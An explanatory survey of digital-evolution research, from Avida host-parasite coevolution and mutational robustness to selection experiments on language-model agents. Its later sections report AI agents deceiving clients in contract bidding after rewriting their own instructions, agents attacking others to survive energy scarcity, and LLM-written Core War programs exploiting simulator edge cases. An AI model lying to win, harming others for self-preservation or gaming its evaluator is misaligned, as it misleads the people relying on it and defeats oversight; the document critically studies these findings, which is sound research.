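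The challenge treatment was meant to remove the parasites' memory. The researchers took a host and generated mutants until one resisted the current parasite. They then generated parasite mutants until one could infect that new host, and repeated the cycle for 50 rounds. Because they kept only one parasite each time, a parasite gained nothing from being able to infect earlier hosts. Complexity stayed low, as expected under the memory explanation. But the procedure also removed all competition among hosts, so the result can't be attributed to the loss of memory alone.

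### Who infects whom

Avida records every infection, so researchers can draw an exact network of which parasites infect which hosts. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) shows how the matching rule can produce different kinds of network. Take three hosts that perform NOT, AND and OR respectively. If each of three parasites performs just one of these tasks, each infects a single host, and the network is modular, meaning that it splits into separate groups. If the first parasite performs NOT, the second NOT and AND, and the third all three, the network is nested, meaning that each parasite after the first infects all the hosts of the one before it and one more.

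Parasites that gain new tasks and keep old ones should produce nested networks. In his doctoral thesis, Zaman (2014) found that coevolved networks in Avida were nested. A network can become nested merely by growing one type and one link at a time, but the Avida networks were more nested than expected from neutral growth of this kind.

*Environmental change makes robust ecological networks fragile* used 100 Avida simulations with randomly varied settings, including the share of processor time that parasites took. *Forbidden versus permitted interactions* reused the results and reports that the host-parasite networks had an average of about 20 hosts, 20 parasites and 89 links, with a maximum of 479 links. The parasite communities became more robust over time, and their robustness peaked within about 50,000 generations. This happened even though parasites became more specialised on average,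 which would be expected to put them at greater risk when a host died out.

Some resistance also arises by accident, when a host gains a task for reasons unrelated to parasites and the task later protects it. *Non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations increase network complexity in interacting digital organisms* (2017) found that such resistance led to more varied hosts and more links between hosts and parasites.

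### Programs that change easily

Evolving with parasites also made it easier for hosts to switch tasks. Zaman and colleagues took the most common host from each of their 2014 populations and tested every possible change to a single instruction. Mutations that swapped one task for another, without changing the number of tasks, were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. Such a mutation lets a host escape its parasites in one step. The difference also held between pairs of hosts that performed the same tasks, so it wasn't just a side effect of performing harder ones.

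Lineages whose code happens to make switching tasks easy are more likely to survive the next wave of parasites, so over time they make up more of the population. This happens even though having offspring that are good at switching doesn't make a host copy itself faster.

Something similar can happen without parasites. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) switched Avida between two environments, each of which rewarded a set of tasks that the other penalised. After about 30,000 generations, they took the most common program in each population and made every possible change to one or two of its 100 instructions, producing about three million mutants of each program. They counted how many of these mutants were perfectly adapted to the opposite environment.

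| Environment | Median number of mutants adapted to the opposite environment |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0 or 1 |
| Switched about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switched about every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |
| New random set of rewarded tasks about every 30 generations | 16 |

Among programs whose environment had switched every 30 generations, about 1.5 per cent of mutants were already suited to the other environment. After a switch, these programs' lineages typically adapted within 3 updates, compared with 19 for lineages whose environment switched every 300 generations. The random environments had no such effect, so the programs were adapting to a repeating pattern. When Kumawat and colleagues also let mutation rates evolve, the rates rose in the environments that switched every 30 generations, which helped populations adapt to entirely new conditions.

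However, changing conditions do not always make programs better at evolving. *The variability of evolvability*, which used a different kind of model, found that the result depended heavily on how genotypes mapped onto fitness and could not be predicted from the pattern of environmental change alone.

### Where the opportunity to steal came from

In all of the parasite experiments, the researchers wrote the first parasite, gave it an instruction for entering hosts, chose the share of a host's processor time it could take, and released it into the population. No ordinary program in these runs could have become a parasite, so the 17 populations that evolved EQU show what can happen to programs under attack but can't be used to estimate how often programs come under attack.

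Fortuna and colleagues describe predators in Avida that come closer to showing this. These runs included an attack instruction that kills a neighbouring program and gives the attacker some of the victim's resources. Programs descended from harmless ancestors acquired the instruction by mutation and became predators. The behaviour evolved, but it still relied on an instruction that someone had put in the language.

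Spirov (2023), in *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites*, makes a much stronger claim, that parasitism is inevitable and appears as soon as there are replicators. Much of his evidence comes from systems like Stringmol, in which programs copy other programs instead of themselves. A mutant that loses its copying code can still leave offspring because its neighbours copy it, and they copy it faster now that it is shorter. Parasites appeared almost at once, and in early experiments they drove everything extinct. In a later version, where programs interacted only with those nearby, replicators and parasites could both survive, and replicators kept mutating into new parasites.

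Tierra fits this pattern too, but Avida under its usual rules does not. Parasitism therefore looks inevitable only where one program can use another's code or processor, and someone has to check whether each system allows that.

The effects of theft depend on the resources a thief must use to steal. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) contrasts Avida, where an external scheduler allocates processor time, with a world in which programs use the same local supply of energy to act, steal and overwrite. Theft there must bring in at least as much energy as it uses, whereas an Avida parasite uses only cycles taken from its host.

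What happens to the victims depends just as much on their defences. Avida's hosts could escape parasites only by changing the task they performed to earn processor time, which is why they evolved to perform EQU. If they could have easily blocked the parasite's inject instruction, parasites would have put no pressure on them to evolve harder tasks. Most ordinary software has defences that don't change the work it does, such as permissions that stop one program from using another's resources.

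The attackers also need to evolve. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) mentions computer viruses as an example of programs that copy themselves but seem unable to evolve. Until someone rewrites it, such a virus is more like Avida's frozen parasites, which increased their hosts' complexity, but by much less than evolving parasites did.

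## Avida: how copying errors decide which program wins

Rewarded tasks, parasites and shorter code all affect how many copies a program makes. But copying errors break some of those copies, and only working copies add to the program's line. When errors are frequent, a program that copies itself slowly can therefore replace a faster one if errors do less damage to its offspring.

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, give an example. Programs A and B copy themselves at the same speed, and half of their offspring have a mutation. One mutation in ten is harmless to A, one in five is harmless to B, and the rest are fatal. If each program has 100 offspring, 55 of A's and 60 of B's survive, so B's line grows about 10 per cent faster. If nearly every offspring had a mutation, B's line would grow twice as fast as A's.

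### Growth after copying errors

Ofria, Adami and Collier, in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, derived a formula for this effect. Suppose that each instruction has a probability *R* of changing when a program copies it, and that a share *v* of such changes do no harm. The chance that an instruction comes through undamaged is then 1 − *R*(1 − *v*). A program of *L* instructions comes through undamaged only if this happens *L* times in a row:

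(1 − *R*(1 − *v*))^*L* ≈ exp(−*RL*(1 − *v*))

The approximation is very close when *R* is small. *RL* is the mean number of mutations per copy, which we can call *U*. Multiplying by the copying rate *w* gives the rate at which a program produces undamaged copies:

effective growth = *w* × exp(−*U*(1 − *v*))

In an invented example, a fast program makes 2.0 copies per unit of time but tolerates only a fifth of its mutations (*w* = 2.0, *v* = 0.2). Its rival makes 1.5 copies and tolerates four fifths (*w* = 1.5, *v* = 0.8).

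| Mutations per copy (*U*) | Growth of the fast program | Growth of the robust program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 1.47 |
| 0.48 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

Only the comparison within each row matters, because in a full world one program can spread only by replacing the other. At *U* = 1, starting from equal numbers, the robust program would outnumber the fast one by about 27 to 1 after ten units of time.

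To find where the order reverses, set the two growth rates equal and solve for *U*:

*U* = ln(2.0/1.5) / (0.8 − 0.2) ≈ 0.48

A bigger speed advantage moves this point to a higher error rate, and a bigger difference in robustness moves it to a lower one.

According to Wilke and Adami, population geneticists missed the effect for over 30 years because they relied on a 1966 result by Kimura and Maruyama, who assumed that the fastest copier had no harmless mutations. If *v* is 0 for both programs, errors reduce their growth by the same factor, and the faster one wins at every error rate.

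Because *U* is proportional to length, a program can reduce its losses by getting shorter. One that grows needs more accurate copying, as the Tierra communities that died out probably did. Ofria and colleagues fixed the length at 100 instructions so that programs could not shrink. They ran 100 populations at each of three error rates, equivalent to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 mutations per copy, and then tested every possible single change to the most common programs. Programs that had evolved at higher error rates tolerated more of these changes. In all three groups, however, the share of harmless changes slowly fell over time. As programs acquired code for rewarded tasks, positions that had previously done nothing became important.

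### Survival of the flattest

In 2001, Claus Wilke, Jia Lan Wang, Ofria, Lenski and Adami published a direct test in *Nature*. They let each of 40 different ancestors evolve in two populations for 1,000 generations. The environments were identical, but programs averaged 0.5 mutations per copy in one population and 2 in the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. In two of the 12, it was more than ten times as fast.

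The researchers then put equal numbers of the fast and slow programs from each of these 12 pairs into a world of 3,600 programs and repeated the contest at a range of mutation rates. The fast program won all 12 contests at low rates, and the slow one won all 12 at high rates. The winner changed at a rate between 0.88 and 3.66 mutations per copy, depending on the pair.

The team called this "survival of the flattest". The name comes from picturing genotypes as points on a map, where neighbouring points differ by one mutation and a point's height is how fast the program copies itself. The fast programs were on high, narrow peaks, where most mutations slow copying sharply. The slow ones were on lower, flatter peaks, where a mutant copies nearly as fast as its parent. Wilke said in Caltech's announcement that organisms "can trade replication speed for robustness against mutations and vice versa".

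The name "survival of the flattest" can mislead, because the winner is still the type that leaves the most working descendants. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* recommends counting both robustness and copying speed as parts of fitness.

The result was the same in all 12 pairs, but the researchers had chosen the pairs with the largest differences in speed. In the other 28, evolving at the higher mutation rate had made less difference to copying speed, or none. The experiment therefore shows that more robust programs can beat faster ones, but not that populations usually lose much speed as they become more robust.

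Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, reran the contests and found that the exact reversal points were unreliable. Avida gives each program a random starting priority so that the programs don't all begin copying at once. The original team used the same set of priorities in every contest between a given pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new priorities for each run, the reversal point rose in eight of the 11 pairs that had a clear one, and the average rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per copy. In one pair it fell from about 3.5 to 0.5, and the twelfth pair showed no clear pattern. Slower programs could still win, but most needed more errors to do so than the first study had suggested. Comas and colleagues doubted that the result applied to RNA viruses, which are among the least accurate copiers in nature but usually have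 only about one mutation per copy or fewer.

The formula also seems too simple for the most extreme pairs. To overcome a tenfold disadvantage in speed at 3.66 mutations per copy, a program's *v* would have to exceed its rival's by at least 0.63. But Edlund and Adami's *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* found that even in programs adapting to high mutation rates, the share of mutations that were harmless often reached only about 30 per cent. The likely explanation is that the formula treats every harmful mutation as fatal. In Avida, many harmful mutations only slow a program down, so a program can also become more robust if its harmful mutations become milder.

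It is less clear how programs become robust. Wilke and Adami said they did not understand it well, although it did not require adding idle code. They suggested that programs stored some information redundantly and gave up highly optimised functions that were easy to break. Edlund and Adami found that important parts of the code became less dependent on one another, so the effects of mutations no longer compounded in the same way.

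A robust type also has to start as a single mutant among faster programs. Wilke simulated this with RNA sequences and found that such a mutant had a chance of taking over whenever its descendants would eventually outgrow the established type. That chance depended mainly on how well its mutated offspring did and little on its own copying speed.

The effect also occurs outside Avida's programming language. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, researchers let neural networks copy themselves with a high mutation rate. Over the experiment, fatal mutations became rarer, while harmless and mildly harmful ones became more common.

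### Why selection settles on too few mutations

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters set the mutation rate. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, let the rate evolve in Avida and found that it usually ended up far below the rate at which a population improves fastest.

The researchers first measured which fixed mutation rate produced the fittest populations. They tried 15 rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per copy, with 50 populations at each. Every population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions and evolved for about 15,000 generations. Each of 77 logic functions doubled the speed of a program that performed it. Populations with about 4.64 mutations per copy ended up fittest.

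The researchers then let each program's mutation rate change slightly when it reproduced. Some populations started at 10 mutations per copy and others at 0.001, but both groups ended up orders of magnitude below the best rate of 4.64. The rates that started high fell straight past it. Populations fixed at the best rate increased their fitness over the ancestor's by the equivalent of about 48 doublings, compared with 15 for those that started high and 4 for those that started low.

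Harmful mutations reduce the number of working offspring immediately, whereas a useful mutation may take hundreds of generations to appear. Even with the generous *v* of 0.8 from the invented example, 4.64 mutations per copy would leave only 40 per cent of copies undamaged. Clune and colleagues put otherwise identical programs into competition, half with the mutation rate that was best in the long run and half with no mutations. The programs without mutations eliminated the others within 40 generations in all 50 runs, even though they could never improve.

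Useful mutations take so long to appear partly because programs often have to get worse before they can get better. On a map of genotypes where height represents fitness, a valley separates the peak they occupy from a higher one. Clune and colleagues tested whether these valleys cause mutation rates to evolve too low. They replaced Avida's usual programs with strings of ten symbols and set the fitness of each string directly. Every 300 generations, they changed which strings were fittest, so there was always something to adapt to. Mutation rates evolved close to the best value when there was no valley or a narrow one, but ended up orders of magnitude too low when the valleys were wider.

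In another test, strings with the best mutation rate in this simpler world, 0.24, competed against strings with a rate of 0.06. When all of them started on the lower side of a valley, the 0.24 strings took over within 300 generations in 149 of 250 runs. When the researchers started just one of the 0.24 strings on the far side, the 0.24 strings took over in 242 runs. Much of the disadvantage of a high mutation rate therefore came from waiting for a mutant to cross the valley. A lower rate also makes the wait longer, which gives an even lower rate more time to spread.

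Clune and colleagues report that mutation rates also evolved too low with a different ancestor, with fewer or more rewarded functions, and with periodic changes in which functions earned rewards. Kumawat and colleagues later found that rapid switching between environments raised mutation rates. The two findings are compatible because a rate can rise and still be below the best one. But accurate copying took no extra time or energy in these Avida runs, while in living things it can, so selection can favor copying that leaves some errors.

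### What follows for software that is copied exactly

Selection in Avida pushed error rates down, but computers can already copy files almost perfectly. LaBar and colleagues note that Avida's programs make perfect copies if the experimenter sets the mutation rate to zero, while even the best DNA-copying enzymes sometimes make mistakes. The software that runs AI agents is closer to that zero setting than to the mutation rates in any of the contests that slow programs won. None of the Avida experiments tested such software, so conclusions about it are inferences from the formula.

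When *U* is 0, the exponential term equals 1 and effective growth is *w*, so a program gains nothing from being robust to copying errors. At one mutation per thousand copies, raising *v* from 0.2 to 0.8 increases growth by only 0.06 per cent, so robustness that slowed a program by more than that would be a disadvantage. This applies only to copying errors. An agent that still works after a change in the tools or websites it uses has a different kind of robustness, which could be valuable however accurately people copy it.

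Exact copying also preserves a faster program's lead. Suppose one program copies itself 5 per cent faster than another, but its *v* is lower by 0.1. At one mutation per copy, it grows 5 per cent more slowly than its rival. With exact copying, it keeps its full 5 per cent lead because all its descendants are as fast as it was. If the two programs started in equal numbers and the rival had *w* = 1, the faster one would outnumber it by about 150 to 1 after 100 units of time.

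The calculation assumes that each program's copying rate stays the same however common the program becomes. Limited rewards could stop the faster type from taking over, as they did in the experiments by Chow and colleagues. Parasites that do best on common hosts could also stop it. A lead would not protect a program from a better version that somebody introduced later.

Without copying errors, selection can only change the proportions of the types that already exist. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models this case with an old and a new lineage of AI systems whose behaviour stays fixed. The population's average behaviour shifts only because one lineage's share grows. Once only one type remains, selection can't change the population any further, and anything new has to come from a deliberate change.

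The formula is of little use for deliberate changes, because it has no term for improvements and assumes that changes occur at random whenever a program copies itself. A developer can test a new version before making thousands of copies, so a bad change may lead to one failed test instead of harming a fixed share of all offspring. The developer can also rewrite many parts at once, so half-finished versions don't have to survive in competition. Software with almost no copying errors could therefore cross the fitness valleys that trapped Clune and colleagues' populations.

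*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) replaces small random mutations with AI systems that design their successors. It represents their evolution as a path through an endlessly branching tree, where each step can be a major redesign and lineages do not return to earlier designs. The model assumes that humans control which systems reproduce, but not which successors those systems propose. Its results depend on that assumption, but its structure shows how much the theory has to change when variation is deliberate.

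Offspring can differ from their parents even when file copying is nearly perfect. Most of the random self-copying programs that LaBar and colleagues found miscopied themselves because of their own instructions, not because of random errors. Copies of an AI agent with identical model files can likewise come to differ because they receive different instructions and store different memories.

Errors also return if a language model has to write out the copy itself, as models did in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026). At first, 5.5 per cent of their offspring were exact copies, but after 16 generations of selection, 92 per cent were. If the mistakes occurred independently, *U* fell from about 2.9 to 0.08. Selection depended only on how many offspring an organism produced and how many of them were viable, so greater accuracy spread without a separate reward for it.

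## Selection experiments with language-model agents

Selection can act on language-model agents even if they play no part in copying themselves. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent counterpart to Avida, an experiment that put twenty agents into a market where their earnings decided which ones survived. All of them ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters' software replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was an altered copy of a profitable agent's.

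### A market for arithmetic

Each run lasted 25 rounds, and in every round all twenty agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They could write out their working before submitting a number. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors carried no penalty, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote.

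At these prices, a right answer in the first market earned an agent 100 units and a wrong one lost it 400, so it had to get 80 per cent of its answers right to break even. In the second market, an agent had to write no more than 100 tokens per problem to break even. The first agents got 37 per cent of answers right and wrote about 310 tokens per problem, so an average agent would have lost just over 200 units a round in either market and gone bankrupt in the fifth round.

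To replace a bankrupt agent, the software picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The request allowed the model to add or remove sentences and constraints but did not mention the market. The agents had no information about the prices, received no feedback, and kept no memory of earlier rounds.

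Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also did ten neutral runs without money or bankruptcy. In these, the software removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents.

| Condition | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens per problem, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
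| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The surviving prompts explain how behaviour changed. By the last rounds of the first market, they included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

Selection in the token market was still incomplete after 25 rounds. At 160 tokens per problem, the average agent was losing 60 units a round, while the average agent in the market with fines was making a profit of 70.

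### What the neutral runs rule out

Accuracy also rose in the neutral runs, from 38 to 67 per cent, even though being right brought no advantage there. The rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for making twelve tests (*p* = 0.117), but with only ten runs, a real effect could easily have gone undetected. They left open the possibility that rewriting has a bias of its own. Claude may tend to add helpful detail when it rewrites a prompt, so prompts could have improved through rewriting alone.

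They therefore compared the markets with the neutral runs as well as with the first round. Compared with the neutral runs, final accuracy was significantly higher in the market with fines, while accuracy and token use were both significantly lower in the token market. Token use was higher in the market with fines, but not significantly, so rewriting alone could account for it.

Accuracy rose 57 percentage points under fines, and 27 of those points remain after subtracting the neutral runs' final level. That probably understates the effect of selection. The neutral runs replaced two agents per round, compared with an average of 0.74 in the market with fines, so they involved much more rewriting and any bias in it had more chances to build up.

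This large change also took very few replacements. In the market with fines, the software replaced about 19 agents in a whole run, fewer than the number of places in the population. EQU took thousands of generations to evolve in Avida, where mutations changed instructions at random and the ancestor could perform no logic operations. Claude could already do arithmetic, and nearly every rewritten prompt was a sensible instruction, so selection only had to favor prompts that made the model use arithmetic more often.

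### Why accuracy fell when errors were free

Accuracy fell in the token market because writing more tokens reduced an agent's profit, and Claude multiplies five-digit numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps. Prompts that saved tokens by suppressing the working therefore produced more wrong answers. The market did not penalise accuracy itself, since an agent that wrote 90 tokens made the same profit whether its answer was right or wrong.

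Biologists use the term "correlated traits" for characteristics that change together for such a reason. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral runs alone, so selection did not create the link, which came from how the model does arithmetic.

The result depended on the prices the experimenters set. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that priced both traits, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If each token cost 0.1 units and a wrong answer cost the full 500, an agent with the first market's final averages would gain about 26 units a round, and one with the token market's final averages would lose 366. The charge for tokens would then still favour brief answers, but not by sacrificing correct ones. However, a market can fine errors only if somebody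 checks the answers, and Pilgrim and colleagues point out that buyers in many fields can't or don't.

Selection for low computation did more damage in an experiment from *Self-Replicating Language Models*, because the selection rule ignored whether a model could copy itself. Each organism was a tiny language model that wrote out its own genome, a program for building and training the next model. In an early version, the software chose parents in proportion to 1/*C*, where *C* is the computation needed to train a model. A mutation then destroyed the settings that controlled training, and the resulting model barely trained and used almost no computation. It took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

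The version whose copies became more accurate over 16 generations used a different rule. Every organism received the same budget *B* of computation. Training used *C* of it, and each offspring cost a further *R*:

number of offspring = (*B* − *C*) / *R*, rounded down

The budget, *B*, was 40 trillion operations, and the amount deducted for each offspring, *R*, was 1 trillion. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion on training and had 24 offspring, two of which were exact copies. A mutant with a slightly larger network used 18.5 trillion and had only 21 offspring, but 12 were exact copies, and its descendants took over. Under this rule, a model that skipped training could have had at most 40 offspring, less than twice as many as the ancestor. The earlier rule set no limit on how much a model could gain by using less computation.

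Pilgrim and colleagues' token market could not collapse like this because software copied the prompts, so an agent's poor arithmetic had no effect on how well its instructions passed to the next agent.

Unrewarded traits can also change without being linked to a rewarded one. Another lineage in *Self-Replicating Language Models* carried 100 short facts in its genome, while selection favored only copying that was reliable and used few resources. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model answered only 84 of the questions about them correctly. This is drift, in which mutations accumulate because selection does not remove them. Drift does not explain the result in the token market, where accuracy did not rise in any of the ten runs and ended far below its level in the neutral runs.

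### One founder's descendants

Pilgrim and colleagues traced every agent back to one of the twenty that started its run. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. On average, 1.3 founding lines survived in the token market, compared with 5.1 in the market with fines and 6.7 in the neutral runs. The high number of bankruptcies does not explain this difference, because the token market replaced 1.99 agents per round, almost exactly as many as the neutral runs.

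The replacement rule made such concentration easy because only the five most profitable agents could become parents, and they could do so repeatedly. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes an agent economy with nearly the opposite rule. That economy also removes agents whose wealth falls below zero, but it typically replaces them with variations of the bankrupt agents, and sometimes a language model amends the failed prompt to correct its faults. Successful agents stay in the population, but most new prompts come from failed ones, so a good prompt has no direct way to fill the population with its descendants.

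Pilgrim and colleagues imposed their replacement rule from outside, and they describe their design as close to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. No agent could copy itself, avoid removal or affect another agent, so parasites could not have evolved. The experiment used only one model and one type of arithmetic problem. The team had also adjusted the rewriting request, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. The experiment shows that selection can shape agents under these rules, but it does not show how often real markets have similar rules.

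### Selection and individual adaptation

The average behaviour of a group of agents can change through selection or through individual adaptation. Suppose five agents write 400 tokens per problem and five write 200. If the first five go bankrupt and copies of the others replace them, selection has lowered the average from 300 to 200, although no agent has changed its behaviour. If all ten agents survive and the wordy ones cut back to 200 after seeing their bills, the average falls by the same amount through individual adaptation.

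Selection requires variation, heredity and differential propagation, whereas a single agent can adapt within one session because it only needs to find out which behavior is rewarded and respond to it.

In the market experiment, Pilgrim and colleagues excluded individual adaptation by withholding prices and results from the agents. They contrast this with a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a donation game. The better-scoring half survived each generation, and new agents devised their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o, and did not change reliably with Gemini 1.5. Because these agents knew the rules and reasoned about them, selection and individual adaptation could both have contributed. The study also had no neutral control to show what passing on advice would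 have done by itself.

### Agents that reproduce in a world of scarce energy

In some experiments, agents reproduce but do not evolve. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple agents compete for a resource. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gained 50 by reaching an energy source, and died when it ran out. It could also share energy, kill another agent to take its energy, or use 150 units to produce an offspring. The instructions described these actions but set no goal.

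In a world with plenty of energy, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced, and their numbers grew exponentially for 200 steps. Most reproduced soon after they had enough energy to do so, but some saved up much more first. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the agents have an intrinsic drive to reproduce. A simpler possible explanation is that reproduction was one of the few actions available and the model had no other task.

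The simulation creates each new agent, using some of the parent's energy. But Masumori and Ikegami describe no inherited differences. The agents in these runs used the same model and started with the same general instructions, so a parent that saved up energy had no evident way to pass this habit on, which selection would require.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the agents' behaviour to training data, because human writing contains a lot of reasoning about survival. Their test of extreme scarcity fits this explanation. They put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source in sight. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and the two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83 per cent of trials. These differences appeared before one generation of agents could have replaced another.

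When the instructions also told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop could equally show that the model follows cues about what kind of story it is in. The sample was also probably small, since all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have gone from five attacks to one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time.

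In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but they complied in only a third of trials when it led through poison that the instructions described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied in both versions. An agent may avoid the poison to protect itself, or because it reasons that it can't collect the treasure if it dies.

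Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, built a similar world for agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and varied how much food they needed each turn. The agents completed 11 or 12 trades when they needed 2 units, 29 when they needed 5, and 8 when they needed 7. Most settings had only one run, so the peak could be due to chance. In a separate run, offspring inherited a mixture of their parents' numerical attributes, such as strength and speed, with mutations. That made selection possible in principle, but only three offspring were born in 40 turns. Pasichnyk attributes the behaviour in all these runs to what the model had learned in training.

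### Core War programs written by a language model

Other experiments do involve selection, but the language model is not what evolves. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify competing programs for Core War, the programming game from 1984. Their software repeatedly took a program from an archive, had the model try to improve it, and tested the new version in battle.

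The software scored each program by how long it survived and how many rivals it outlived. In a battle between *N* programs lasting up to *T* steps, *N*/*T* points were available at each step, and the programs still running shared them equally:

score = sum over all steps survived of (*N*/*T*) × 1/(number of programs still running)

Suppose two programs fight and one destroys the other halfway through. Each earns half a point in the first half, and the survivor earns a full point in the second, for a final score of 1.5 to 0.5. If both survive to the end, they get one point each, so a program gains by eliminating its rival early.

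A new version entered the archive only if it beat the existing program of its type. A program's type depended on how many parallel processes it started and how much memory it used. Separating programs by type kept different approaches available for further changes. Kumar and colleagues got worse results when they treated all programs as a single type.

The first experiment evolved programs against each of 294 human-written opponents, with 1,000 changes per opponent. Without evolution, a program from GPT-4.1 mini beat an average of 1.7 per cent of these opponents. Together, the evolved programs beat 89 per cent, and beat or drew with 96 per cent. But most were specialists, and a single evolved program beat or drew with only 28 per cent on average.

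Kumar and colleagues then added each round's winner to the opponents for the next round, so a new program had to cope with all its predecessors. They ran 96 series of these rounds and tested the winners against 317 programs written by people. Later winners tended to do better against these unfamiliar opponents, and one evolved program beat 80 per cent of them. When new programs faced ten earlier winners instead of only the latest one, rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, became 77 per cent less common. Keeping old winners had a similar effect to the memory of Avida's parasites, which stopped hosts from escaping by returning to old tasks, except that here the experimenters chose to retain the old opponents.

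Winners from separate series also became more alike in which opponents they could beat, but their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and appeared only in averages over many series. It suggests that selection favored certain behavior but no particular code for producing it, just as separate Avida populations evolved different code for EQU.

Selection in these experiments acted on the Core War programs. The archive software copied them, and a score chosen by the researchers determined which ones it kept. GPT-4.1 mini stayed the same throughout and was not given the results of the battles. Its changes to the programs replaced random copying errors, and its knowledge of programming made them much less likely to ruin a program. Some programs also copied themselves in memory during a battle, but those copies were not added to the archive.

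Some of the language model's programs also exploited edge cases in the simulator, for example by producing extremely large numbers, and Kumar and colleagues had to add code to handle these cases.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which two agents bid against each other for a contract. Each agent rewrote its own instructions and was never replaced, so there was no selection among agents. Each had a private profile that listed its real abilities, costs and limits. In one scenario, the first bidder could meet the client's budget but not the deadline, and the second could meet the deadline but not the budget. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, which compared their claims with their profiles.

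The agent revised its instructions only once, after reviewing a session of five rounds and working out why it had won or lost. Ying and colleagues tested six models on 50 scenarios. The table gives their results for agents whose instructions neither permitted nor forbade deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before → after | Sessions with a false claim, before → after | False claims per session, before → after |
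|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that agents learn to win by refining their deception. The agents' written reflections suggest that they lied on purpose. When the agents had no guidance about honesty, Gemini's reflections included an explicit choice to deceive in 80 per cent of turns and Qwen's in 60 per cent.

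But all six models already made false claims in most sessions before the rewrite. Their win rates then rose at least fourfold, while the number of false claims rose by only 3 to 16 per cent. The extra lies alone are unlikely to explain so many extra wins. Agents may have learned to lie more convincingly, or to address the client's requirements more directly. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose more sharply, for example from 52 to 68 per cent for Qwen, but this measure is hard to interpret. The "before" figures come from a test with one turn per session, so the share of turns containing a falsehood should equal the share of sessions containing one. For Qwen, however, the shares were 52 per cent of turns and 88 per cent of sessions.

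Ying and colleagues also gave some agents guidance before the rewrite. When encouraged to stay honest, Gemini won every contract in a smaller set of ten scenarios, so the experiment does not show that agents had to embrace deception to win. It also does not show that Gemini won by being honest, because Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session under this guidance, compared with about 3.7 under neutral guidance, although they made them in fewer turns. Instructions developed with encouragement to deceive worked better in unfamiliar scenarios, winning every contract in nine new scenarios for both Gemini and Qwen, compared with 67 per cent for Qwen's honesty-guided instructions.

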